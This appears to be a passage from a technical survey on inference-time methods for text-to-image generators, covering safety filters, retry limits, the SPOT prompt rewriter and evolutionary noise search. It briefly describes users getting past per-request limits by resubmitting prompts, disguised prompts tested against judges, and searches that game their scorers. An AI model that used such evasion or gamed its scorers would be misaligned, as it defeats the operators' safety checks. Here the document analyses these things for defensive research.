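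That is a large improvement for harmless users at about the same level of safety. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from InGuard working inside the generator, because the two systems also had different rules. The outer guardrail refused prompts at a lower level of sexual content than InGuard did, and it could not modify a prompt and continue. InGuard also needs access to embeddings and denoising steps, which users of a closed service don't have. The outer guardrail had only one try per request, and nobody has reported how it would compare if it could replace blocked images with new ones.

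### Retry limits, second filters and human review

The simplest protection is to stop after a few tries and refuse. For the filter with m = 5% and b = 10%, a limit of three works out as follows:

| Unsafe images from the prompt | Refused, one try | Refused, three tries | Unsafe image delivered, one try | Unsafe image delivered, three tries | Unsafe image delivered, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
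| 1% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 94.2% | 83.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 84.6% |

With a limit of three tries, the system almost never refuses the harmless prompt and still refuses most requests for the dangerous one. The limit works because repeated failures are evidence that the prompt is dangerous. The calculation optimistically assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent across draws. A filter that mistakes a medical diagram for gore will probably block the next versions too, and the user will be refused after three tries.

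A user can also easily get around a per-request limit by resubmitting the prompt. Sending the 99% prompt 20 times, with one draw each, gives a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. The operator therefore has to count failures across requests, and preferably across small variations in wording.

Adding a second filter can reduce the share of accepted images that are unsafe. If two filters each miss 5% of unsafe images and block 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25% of unsafe images and pass 81% of safe ones. For the 99% prompt, the unsafe share of accepted images then falls from 85% to 23%, but getting an accepted image takes about 95 draws on average, so in practice nearly all such requests would be refused under a retry limit. For the 30% prompt, the unsafe share falls from 2.3% to 0.13%, with fewer than two draws on average.

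It is difficult to find filters that fail independently. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two image filters, NSFW-I and Q16, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For prompts asking for explicit sexual content, the share that produced a risky image fell from 98% to 17% with NSFW-I, but only to 83% with Q16. For bloody scenes, the share was 68% without a filter, 67% with NSFW-I and 18% with Q16. The filters complement each other well in these two categories, but using both would hardly help with company logos, where the share was 74% without a filter, 74% with NSFW-I and 72% with Q16.

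Combining these two with two prompt filters reduced the overall share from 79% to 8.9%. Most of that reduction came from a keyword list, which alone lowered the share to 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues had written the list for the categories in their own benchmark. They did not report how many harmless requests the combination blocked.

Some harms escape every filter in the system. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains prompts for scenes that look ordinary but carry an insulting, political or religious meaning in one part of the world. Native speakers confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. When a subset was tested on five generators as shipped, 96.3% of the prompts got past both the text and image filters. The prompts contained no tricks to confuse a classifier. The filters had not learned these cultural meanings, and a second filter trained on similar data would probably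 miss them too.

The rule for combining filters also matters. Requiring an image to pass all of them catches the most unsafe images, but it also blocks every harmless image that any one filter wrongly flags. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large training dataset, illustrates the effect of strictness. The dataset's developers ran three detectors for sexual and other unsuitable content with cautious thresholds, and images just over one of those thresholds were only mildly unsafe. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) take a weighted average of two detectors' scores instead. This blocks fewer harmless images, but with equal weights and a cut-off of 0.5, an image that scores 0.9 on one detector and 0 on the other would pass.

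People can supply knowledge that the filters lack. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South collected generated images that they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 often disagreed with them about the category of harm. People also make mistakes. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed people and models images that some policies allow and others forbid, and asked whether each image complied with a written policy. People were right 88–90% of the time. The best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 74%, and existing dedicated classifiers averaged about 50%, no better than guessing. The reference answers came from rules applied to descriptions that other models had written, so some of the apparent human errors may be errors in the reference answers.

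Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of unsafe images and rejects 10% of safe ones, independently of the filter. Reviewing the accepted images from the 99% prompt would lower the unsafe share only from 85% to 38%, so it would be better to refuse the prompt.

Reviewers' time is also limited, so the operator must choose what to show them. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text filter, notes that when harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. With a prompt that yields 1% unsafe images, 91% of the images that the example filter blocks are safe. Reviewers who checked the accepted images instead would have to look at about 1,800 to find one unsafe image. Their time is better spent on prompts that fail several times in a row, because they can tell from the prompt and a few blocked images whether the filter or the request is at fault.

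### Best-of-N for graded rewards

A graded reward, such as an aesthetic score, does not include an accept-or-reject decision that could end sampling. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N independent samples, therefore needs N to be fixed in advance and always takes N evaluations.

One can work out how far this moves the model without knowing anything about the reward. Give each sample a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's samples that it beats. For a single random draw, v is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of N draws has density N·vᴺ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-N makes a sample of rank v more or less likely. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the winning samples:

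KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log v) = log N − (N − 1)/N

since log v averages −1/N for the winner. The divergence is 0.19 for N = 2, 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and about 4.5 for N = 240. Retrying against a filter that accepts 1.1% of samples has the same divergence as best-of-240.

The formula is exact if no two samples can tie, and an upper bound otherwise. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains this for language models, but the argument does not depend on the samples being text. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows how loose the bound can become. When there are few possible outputs, the true divergence levels off once N exceeds their number, while the bound keeps growing. A pass-or-fail reward is an extreme case, because all passing samples tie. If half the samples pass, best-of-240 has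 a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives a bound of 4.5.

The divergence of 4.5 is an average over the winning images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, by N − 1 − log N, which is about 234 for N = 240. This bound is so large because samples of ordinary quality almost disappear, since an image of median reward would have to beat 239 others. Variety unrelated to quality survives, but anything that tends to accompany a slightly lower reward becomes rare.

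The gains slow down because each new draw has to beat all the earlier ones. After N draws, the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1/(N + 1). An even chance of improving on the best of 240 draws requires another 240. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 240 about 2.8 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 takes 900 more evaluations and gains about 0.7 standard deviations, which is less than the 0.85 gained by going from one draw to three.

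## Rewriting the prompt until a safety judge accepts the image

If only 2% of a prompt's images pass a safety filter, rewording the prompt may work better than trying it another 50 times. Like retrying, rewording only requires being able to enter a prompt and see the resulting image. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) automates the rewording. A language model proposes new versions of the prompt and ranks them, the generator makes an image from the best one, and a vision-language model (VLM) judges whether the image is safe. If the VLM rejects the image, the procedure starts again.

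### The safe set and the nearest safe prompt

Lee and colleagues give every image x an unsafety score U(x) between 0 (harmless) and 1 (unsafe). Since images vary with the noise, the risk of a prompt c is an average:

u(c) = average of U(x) over the images x that the generator makes from c

The safe set at threshold τ contains every prompt whose risk is at most τ. If U is a yes-or-no score and τ is 0.05, a prompt is in the safe set when no more than 5% of its images are unsafe. An ideal rewriter would leave prompts in the safe set unchanged and replace any other prompt with the nearest one in the set, an operation called projection. SPOT measures the distance d between two prompts by turning each into a vector with a sentence encoder and taking the angle between the vectors, in radians. Prompts with similar meanings should have a small angle between them.

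Computing the projection exactly would mean generating many images from every possible prompt. SPOT instead compares a few candidates and predicts their risk from the text alone. A candidate c′ gets the score

J = d(c, c′) + α · max(0, û(c′) − τ)

where c is the user's prompt, û(c′) is the predicted risk and α is the price of exceeding the threshold. The lowest J wins. Lee and colleagues use τ = 0.05 and α = 20.

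If a candidate's predicted risk is 0.05 or less, its score J depends only on its distance from the user's prompt. The user's prompt is at distance zero, so if its predicted risk is also within this limit, it scores J = 0. No rewrite can have a lower J, so SPOT leaves harmless prompts unchanged.

Above the threshold, each extra 0.01 of predicted risk counts against a prompt as much as an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Since no angle exceeds π, a prompt with a predicted risk above about 0.21 ranks below any prompt under the threshold, even one on a completely different subject.

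### How two letters become a score

The language model and the VLM both answer a multiple-choice question, with A for SAFE and B for UNSAFE. The chosen letter alone would be another pass-or-fail verdict, so SPOT reads the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. It adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write A, for instance with a bracket or a space, to get p_A, and does the same for B. The score is

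û = σ(log p_B − log p_A) = p_B / (p_A + p_B)

For example, p_A = 0.06 and p_B = 0.90 give a score of 0.94. If neither letter is among the 20 most likely tokens, the score is 0.5, which fails at τ = 0.05.

A score of 0.05 means the model gives A 19 times the probability of B. The share of unsafe images among those that score 0.05 could be higher or lower than 5%. The format of the question seems to matter little. When Lee and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two letters, the share of inappropriate images changed by at most one percentage point.

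Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, proposes the rewrites and predicts their risk without seeing any image. SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, a safety-aligned model of the same size, judges the image. The method doesn't need access to the generator's internals, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on open generators.

### One prompt through the algorithm

One of Lee and colleagues' example prompts is "A xenophobic graffiti defaces the wall of a multicultural neighborhood". The candidates and numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

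| Candidate | Distance | Predicted risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 0 | 0.94 | 17.80 |
| Graffiti covers a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| A bowl of fruit on a kitchen table | 1.45 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| A colourful mural brightens a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The mural wins, the search stops after one round, and the generator makes a single image of the mural. In a real run, the language model writes 16 candidates at a time. If the winner's predicted risk is still above 0.05, the model writes 16 variations on it, for up to three rounds.

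Suppose the judge gives this image a score of 0.30, perhaps because the wall still has slogans on it. SPOT discards the image and starts over from the user's prompt with new candidates. If the next image scores 0.03, the user receives it.

The plain graffiti prompt preserves more of the request than the mural prompt does, yet it scores lower than even the bowl of fruit. The formula does little to protect the meaning once the predicted risk is a few hundredths too high. Rewrites stay on the subject mainly because the language model is told to preserve the main subjects, the camera angle and the style.

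The judge's verdict can trigger another attempt, but it gives the language model no information about what was wrong. This is a weakness for prompts that read as harmless but produce unsafe images. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives "zombie" and the name of the burlesque performer Dita Von Teese as examples of words with this effect. If the predicted risk of such a prompt is below 0.05, the prompt scores J = 0 on every attempt. As Lee and colleagues write the algorithm, SPOT then only retries the same prompt with new noise.

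### The smallest change that can make a prompt safe

Lee and colleagues prove that no method can lower a prompt's risk without changing which images the prompt produces, and they give a minimum for the change. They measure the change by total variation, D, which is the largest difference, across all possible collections of images, between the probability of getting an image from the collection before the intervention and the probability after it. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new images have no overlap.

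The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose a level t between 0 and 1 and consider all images with an unsafety score of at least t. By the definition of D, the probability of getting one of them changes by at most D.
2. Plot this probability against t. The area under the curve is the average unsafety score, because an image with a score of 0.7 counts towards the curve for every t up to 0.7 and so contributes 0.7 to the area.
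3. The curves before and after are never more than D apart, and t covers an interval of length 1. The two areas, and therefore the two average scores, differ by at most D.

It follows that

risk after ≥ risk before − D

To lower a prompt's risk from 0.51 to 0.05, D must be at least 0.46. A prompt already at 0.05 or below needs no change, so Lee and colleagues argue for intervening only on risky prompts.

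The bound holds for every method, including fine-tuning and plain retrying. Retrying with a perfect yes-or-no filter meets it exactly. For example, if 51% of a prompt's images are unsafe, discarding them brings the risk to 0 with a D of 0.51. Rewriting usually changes much more than the minimum. The hateful graffiti prompt and the mural prompt have almost no likely images in common, so D between them is close to 1, whatever their risks. The figure of 0.46 therefore does not show how much SPOT changes the images.

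Lee and colleagues also compared methods by how many inappropriate images they produced and how much they changed the images generated from harmless captions. Among the methods tested, the safer ones tended to change these images more. The comparison doesn't test the bound, which allows harmless prompts to stay unchanged.

### Results on three versions of Stable Diffusion

The experiments used 8,000 risky test prompts from CoProV2, 4,703 from I2P and 932 from Unsafe Diffusion. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings only on CoProV2, so results on the other two sets show how well the method transfers. They counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16, a general classifier, or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it, so the judge that selects the images played no part in the final scoring.

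| Inappropriate images | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 4% | 36% → 6% | 52% → 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 5% | 35% → 6% | 55% → 4% |
| SDXL | 49% → 3% | 31% → 4% | 47% → 2% |

These large reductions also hold on prompts and generators not used in tuning. The operator can adjust the strictness through τ without retraining. On CoProV2, the share of inappropriate images rose steadily as τ increased from 0.05 to 0.5.

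Separate detectors also make mistakes. Q16 stopped almost no company logos in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and NudeNet doesn't check for them. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison only once because of the cost and report no error bars, so a one-percentage-point difference between two methods means little.

The harmless prompts were 3,000 captions of everyday photographs from COCO. SPOT left 97.7% of them unchanged, and standard measures of image quality and of how well the images matched the captions barely changed.

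However, COCO is an easy test for this method. The judge's instructions describe safe content as suitable for a children's picture book or a "COCO-style dataset", so the test captions nearly match the definition of safe. Besides removing unsafe content, the rewriter must make the scene bright, cheerful and fit for very young children, even if this changes the original atmosphere. A rainy funeral or a film noir street is harmless but not cheerful, so 97.7% probably overstates how often SPOT would leave such prompts alone.

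### What the text-only ranking saves

SPOT ranks candidates by their text and has the VLM judge only the winner's image, because judging an image for every candidate would be slow. In Lee and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on H100 processors, this took 0.38 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.93 seconds when they used the VLM throughout the search.

This works only if the predicted risk correlates with the judge's verdict. To check, Lee and colleagues generated one image from each of 1,000 original CoProV2 prompts and had the judge score it. Overall, 4.4% of the images passed. The pass rate was 90% for the 1% of prompts with the lowest predicted risk, and 36% for the lowest 10%.

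The ranking is clearly useful, but the 90% comes from nine out of ten images, and all 1,000 prompts were originals rather than rewrites. SPOT's results in operation are a better guide. It found an acceptable image for 96.4% of prompts and needed 1.78 attempts on average, so about 54% of the images it generated passed (96.4 / 1.78).

The language model's quality matters too. When a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters did the rewriting and ranking, 12% of the CoProV2 images were inappropriate.

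The 4.4% pass rate also shows how strict the judge is. Q16 and NudeNet together flag only about half of the images from such prompts, so the judge must reject at least four in ten images that both detectors pass. SPOT therefore needs more attempts, and users lose many acceptable pictures.

### Where SPOT fails

For the remaining 3.6% of prompts, SPOT uses up its attempts without finding an image that the judge accepts. It then returns the last image, although repeated rejections suggest that the prompt is dangerous. If SPOT refused instead, the 3.6% would get no image.

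As with plain retrying, an accepted image can still be unsafe. The judge also checks only one image, whereas the safe set depends on the average over all of a prompt's images, so a user who reuses an accepted prompt with new noise has no assurance that the new image is safe. The rewriting is also not a true projection, because a projection would leave its own output unchanged. When Lee and colleagues ran SPOT on its own rewrites, it changed 22% of them.

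They also tried four published methods for disguising unsafe prompts. The share of inappropriate images on CoProV2 rose from 4% to at most 6%, which suggests that garbled text alone doesn't defeat the judge. One of their printed examples is puzzling, though. The disguised prompt is mostly random letters, yet the rewrite mentions a wall and a multicultural neighbourhood, which appear in the original prompt but not in the disguised one.

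Sometimes the user is asking for the unsafe content itself. All four printed rewrites of the disguised graffiti prompts describe murals, and two add sunshine. Someone who wants to illustrate an article about racist vandalism would get a picture of nearly the opposite, and might not be told why. For requests like this one, it would be more honest to refuse openly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the meaning can conflict with meeting the threshold. But they measured the match to the prompt only on the harmless captions, so their results don't show how much of a risky request the rewriting preserves.

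### Three earlier rewriters

SPOT had three close predecessors. Lee and colleagues ran all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | When it checks an image | Inappropriate: CoProV2, I2P, Unsafe Diffusion | COCO captions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSI | Never | 16%, 15%, 19% | 25.9% |
| VALOR | Once, after any rewriting | 16%, 18%, 18% | 92.4% |
| IPR | Before each rewrite | 8%, 8%, 9% | 54.9% |
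| SPOT | After each attempt | 4%, 6%, 4% | 97.7% |

SPOT has the best result in every column, but some of its lead in safety may arise because, unlike the other methods, it requires scenes to be suitable for small children.

*Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced POSI as the first safety rewriter for generators whose internals are hidden. POSI is a language model trained first on pairs of risky prompts and safer versions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites whose images had a low Q16 score and matched the rewritten prompt according to CLIP. Because the user's original prompt was not part of that comparison, an image could earn a high reward for showing something the user never asked for. A penalty for moving away from the model's first-stage behaviour limits this problem.

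In use, POSI rewrites the prompt once, without checking the generated image. On 300 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the share of inappropriate images from 49% to 24% as measured by Q16 and NudeNet, and from 25% to 13% as measured by another classifier. The share fell by about half on both measures, although Q16 and NudeNet flagged about twice as many images as the other classifier.

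"POSI" may also refer to different implementations in different comparisons. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) describes the original implementation as unavailable and instead uses GPT-4o-mini with written instructions, although Wu and colleagues' paper links to code.

VALOR, by Zhao and colleagues, checks each prompt first and has a language model rewrite only those it flags. It looks for forbidden words, phrases similar to known unsafe ones, and combinations of a sensitive place and an unsuitable act, such as pole dancing in a parliament. A separate check looks for prohibitions, because image generators handle negation badly and may respond to "naked running is forbidden" with naked runners. If the resulting image fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in illustration style" to the prompt and generates one more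 image.

On sexual prompts from I2P, VALOR raised the share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7% and added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. In an experiment without the text checks, the system rewrote every prompt, so it missed no unsafe ones but altered all the harmless ones, compared with 6.5% of them when it used the checks.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the generated image to guide the rewriting, which SPOT doesn't do. The method, IPR, generates an image from the user's prompt and shows both to a fine-tuned VLM. The VLM either keeps the image or writes a new prompt, for up to three rounds. On the 300 I2P prompts that Wu and colleagues used, 18% of images were inappropriate after one round and 13% after three. Q16 was used in both training and scoring, so Jeon and colleagues also checked the results with a second classifier.

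Each round also moved the images further from what the user had asked for, partly because the 3-billion-parameter VLM rarely accepted an image that was good enough. Within three rounds it had accepted an image for only 15% of prompts, although about half of the images from the unmodified prompts were already acceptable. A 7-billion-parameter version accepted an image for 89% of prompts. Its images matched the requests better, and 16% were inappropriate.

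Jeon and colleagues also show examples from DALL-E 3, a closed generator, but give no measurements for it. They say the method's main limitation is that it has to generate images repeatedly.

### Searching prompts for other objectives

The same approach works for any objective that can be scored. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) used it to get generators to draw everything the user asked for. In their method, OPT2I, a language model receives the five best prompts so far with their scores and writes five new ones. This repeats for up to 30 rounds, and the generator makes four images from each new prompt.

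The score comes from a list of yes-or-no questions about the request. If the request is for a snow-covered bike lying on the ground, the questions are whether there is a bike, whether it is lying on the ground and whether snow covers it. Another model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of these features that the image shows correctly. The questions refer to the user's original prompt, so leaving details out of a rewrite doesn't make the test easier. The language model also sees the individual answers, because Mañas and colleagues found a single score too coarse to show what needed fixing.

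OPT2I raised the score by up to 24.9 percentage points on a set of difficult prompts, but most of that gain didn't depend on the feedback. With the same generator and language model, best-of-N applied to prompts gained 22.2 points by writing 150 paraphrases without seeing any scores and keeping the best one. Giving the language model the history of scores added less than 3 points.

A search took about 10 minutes on average for ordinary captions and 28 minutes for the difficult prompts, on older V100 processors. The score also had faults. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", all the optimized prompts reached a perfect score even though the images showed the wrong number of cups. Mañas and colleagues warn that searching harder could make such failures worse.

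OPT2I's instructions to the language model describe what the score measures. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no such description is given, for example when the reward reflects one person's taste. Removing the description from a search like OPT2I's roughly doubled the number of prompts needed to reach the same reward.

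RATTPO has the language model work out its own description of the reward. In each round, the model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts and proposes four explanations for the difference, such as that prompts with more detail about the lighting score higher. It then writes two new prompts based on each explanation. The new scores show which explanations were useful, and the next round starts from these results.

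Kim and colleagues tested RATTPO with 160 prompts per search on four kinds of reward, including the preferences of ten individual users. RATTPO beat every other method that had no description of the reward, even with only half as many prompts to try. It did about as well as OPT2I on OPT2I's own objective. The researchers scored the winning prompts on ten new noise vectors, which was sensible because the highest of 160 noisy scores is partly luck.

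A judge that can write can explain what is wrong instead of returning a number. *VQQA* (2026) does this for video, using a VLM's criticism to revise the prompt. It calls the criticism a "semantic gradient", although nothing is differentiated and the method needs no access to the generator's weights. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a similar loop for images, in which a Gemini model either passes the image or lists faults in its structure, its match to the request and its appearance. The corrections mostly fixed missing objects, wrong relations and poor layout. Further rounds helped little once the main errors were gone.

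## Evolving the starting noise

A user who can choose the starting noise can keep the prompt fixed and search for noise that produces a better image. Best-of-N does this by drawing every noise vector independently. A search can also use the scores of earlier images to decide which noise to try next. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) does so with algorithms that keep the best candidates and vary them. The method needs only a score for each finished image and a generator that accepts a noise vector.

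### Random search and zero-order search

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested two simpler searches. Their random search is best-of-N under another name. Zero-order search starts from one random noise vector, the pivot, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a few new noise vectors at a fixed distance from the pivot.
2. Generate an image from each and score it.
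3. Make the best of them the new pivot.

Evolving the starting noise only works if similar noise vectors give images of similar quality. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, plotted noise vectors on a two-dimensional map and found that nearby vectors tended to have similar scores. Such a map is weak evidence about a space with thousands of dimensions, but the success of local searches also supports the assumption.

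Ma and colleagues generated 96 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev, a large open model, and used ImageReward as the score. Random search raised the average score from 0.97 to 1.58, and zero-order search raised it to 1.50. They attribute the difference to the locality of zero-order search, which uses its whole budget to refine one starting point that may be poor.

They also compared zero-order search with gradient ascent on the noise, using a smaller model and a classifier's confidence as the reward. They counted each gradient step as three ordinary ones. Gradient ascent improved faster at first but had no clear lead later. Tang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for gradients on the aesthetic score, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the reward and the model.

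### The choice of scorer

The scorer mattered more than the search method. Ma and colleagues ran random search with each of three scorers and with an ensemble that averages an image's rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search, then graded the winning images from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

| Score the search maximised | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
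|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP (match to the prompt) | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching for either a high aesthetic score or a good match to the prompt slightly worsened the other. The ensemble's grade was 2.1 points higher than the aesthetic scorer's. Switching from random to zero-order search never changed the grade by more than a point.

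No scorer was best for everything. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether the colours, shapes, counts and positions match the prompt, ImageReward beat the ensemble in all six categories. The ensemble gives a third of its weight to the aesthetic score, which does not depend on the prompt. Searching with the aesthetic score alone lowered the result for textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

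Ma and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for a search that overfits to the scorer's biases. When they used a classifier as the scorer, individual images improved but the set became less varied. The classifier scores one image at a time, so variety across the set does not affect the scores.

### A genetic algorithm

Zero-order search has one pivot. A genetic algorithm has a population of candidates and produces new ones by combining them. Suppose the noise vectors have only four numbers, so that their typical length is 2, and the first generation looks like this (the scores are invented):

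| Candidate | Noise | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, −0.5, 0.8, −1.3) | 2.00 | 0.9 |
| B | (−0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.9) | 2.01 | 0.7 |
| C | (0.3, −1.1, −1.4, 0.8) | 1.97 | 0.2 |
| D | (−1.6, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1) | 2.01 | −0.3 |

Selection comes first. In a tournament of two, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and makes the better one a parent. If it draws A and C, and then B and D, the parents are A and B.

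Crossover mixes the parents' numbers. In uniform crossover, the algorithm flips a coin at each position to decide which parent supplies the number. If the first two numbers come from A and the last two from B, the child is (1.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.9). The unused numbers make a second child, (−0.4, 1.5, 0.8, −1.3).

Mutation adds a small random number to each position. Adding (0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1) to the first child gives (1.3, −0.6, 0.9, 1.0). The generator then makes an image from this vector. If the image scores 1.1, the child can take D's place in the next generation. Many genetic algorithms also carry over the best few candidates unchanged, so the best score never falls.

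Jajal and colleagues use CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm originally developed for training neural networks. Besides crossover and mutation, it shuffles numbers between candidates. For example, it may take the four numbers in the first position (1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −1.6) and redistribute them among A, B, C and D.

### An evolution strategy

An evolution strategy keeps a Gaussian distribution instead of a population. The Gaussian has a mean and a spread for each number in the noise vector. In every generation, the algorithm draws new candidates from the Gaussian, then moves the mean towards those that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

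Suppose there are two numbers, with mean (1.20, −0.50) and a spread of 0.10 each. Let s be a candidate's offset from the mean, measured in spreads. Four candidates are drawn, with an average score of 0.6:

| Offset s | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| (0.5, −1.5) | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| (−1.0, 0.0) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Multiplying each offset by its value in the last column and summing gives (0.70, −0.10). With a step size of 1, the mean moves by this sum times the spread, to (1.27, −0.51).

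The update to the spread uses the same weights but replaces s with s² − 1, which is positive for candidates more than one spread from the mean. The sums are 0 and 0.20, so the first spread stays at 0.10 and the second grows to 0.10 · e^(0.20/2), or about 0.11. The second grows mainly because the fourth candidate, whose second value equaled the mean's, scored badly.

Jajal and colleagues tested two evolution strategies, SNES and PGPE. SNES uses this kind of update with rank-based weights. PGPE comes from reinforcement learning and also uses the scores to estimate how to change the mean and spread.

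The weighted sum estimates the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, without differentiating the reward. With few candidates, the estimate is very rough. In a space of 16,384 dimensions, 16 random directions capture only about √(16/16,384), or 1/32, of the true gradient's length, so even the best estimate from one such generation would point about 88 degrees away from the gradient.

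### Staying on the noise shell

Uniform crossover has an advantage over averaging two noise vectors, which shortens them from 128 to about 91. If the parents are independent draws of Gaussian noise, the child is too. To see this, let p be the probability of copying a number from the first parent and Φ(t) the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most t. For any number in the child,

probability that it is at most t = p · Φ(t) + (1 − p) · Φ(t) = Φ(t)

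The numbers also remain independent of each other, so the child is as typical as a fresh draw.

Jajal and colleagues give this proof, but it covers only parents that are independent random draws. After selection and repeated crossover, the parents soon no longer meet that condition. Even then, two complementary children have the same total squared length as their parents, though their individual lengths can differ. In the example, the children's squared lengths are 3.31 and 4.74 and the parents' are 4.02 and 4.03, and both pairs add up to 8.05. With 16,384 numbers instead of four, each child of two unrelated parents on the shell will typically have a length within about 0.5 of 128. CoSyNE's shuffling also leaves the population's total squared length unchanged.

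Mutation is less safe. Jajal and colleagues typically add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which adds about 164 to the squared length each time. One mutation takes the length only from 128 to 128.6, but 14 in a row would take it to about 137, and 49 to about 156, if every number mutated each time and selection did not favour shorter vectors. He and colleagues avoid this drift by shrinking the parent before adding noise:

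child = √(1 − β²) · parent + β · (fresh noise)

If the parent is on the shell, the child's expected squared length is (1 − β²) · 16,384 + β² · 16,384 = 16,384 for any mutation strength β.

For evolution strategies, the starting distribution matters. With a mean of zero and a spread of 1, the candidates are ordinary noise at first, but if the spread shrinks to 0.5 while the mean stays near zero, their length drops to only 64. Jajal and colleagues saw image quality fall after a few updates, so they placed the initial mean at a random point on the shell and made the spread small. This preserves image quality, but the search starts in a single neighbourhood, as zero-order search does, whereas CoSyNE starts with 16 unrelated candidates.

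Jajal and colleagues also tried searching for a transformation of one fixed noise vector z:

z′ = Az + b

If b is zero and the matrix A is orthonormal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles, then z′ has the same length as z, because |Az|² = zᵀAᵀAz = zᵀz. Changing the entries of A freely would break its orthonormality. To restore it, the algorithm uses a QR decomposition, which writes A as an orthonormal matrix Q times a triangular matrix R. It then replaces A with Q.

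For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 6), which is about five times as long. Its Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and turns (1, 1) into (−0.2, 1.4), which has the same length as (1, 1).

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a full matrix would have about 268 million entries. Jajal and colleagues rotate only across the model's four channels, so a 4×4 matrix is enough. An orthonormal 4×4 matrix has six degrees of freedom, so with b = 0 the search can reach only a small part of the shell.

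### Results after 15 generations

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a benchmark that tests things like counting, unusual combinations and rare words. Each search ran for 15 steps with a population of 16. DNO, the gradient-based noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues, ran for 15 steps on a single noise vector. The file sizes come from separate runs that minimised JPEG size.

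| Method, searching the noise directly | Best ImageReward | Median ImageReward in the best population | Smallest file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 1.38 | 39.5 kB |
| Zero-order search | 1.46 | 0.97 | 53.3 kB |
| Best-of-N | 1.41 | 0.38 | 66.9 kB |
| SNES | 1.39 | 0.78 | 71.3 kB |
| PGPE | 1.26 | 0.92 | 88.3 kB |
| DNO | 0.71 | – | 94.6 kB |

CoSyNE also had the best scores for CLIP and HPSv2. When it searched over transformations instead, its ImageReward score fell to 1.53, which was still better than zero-order search.

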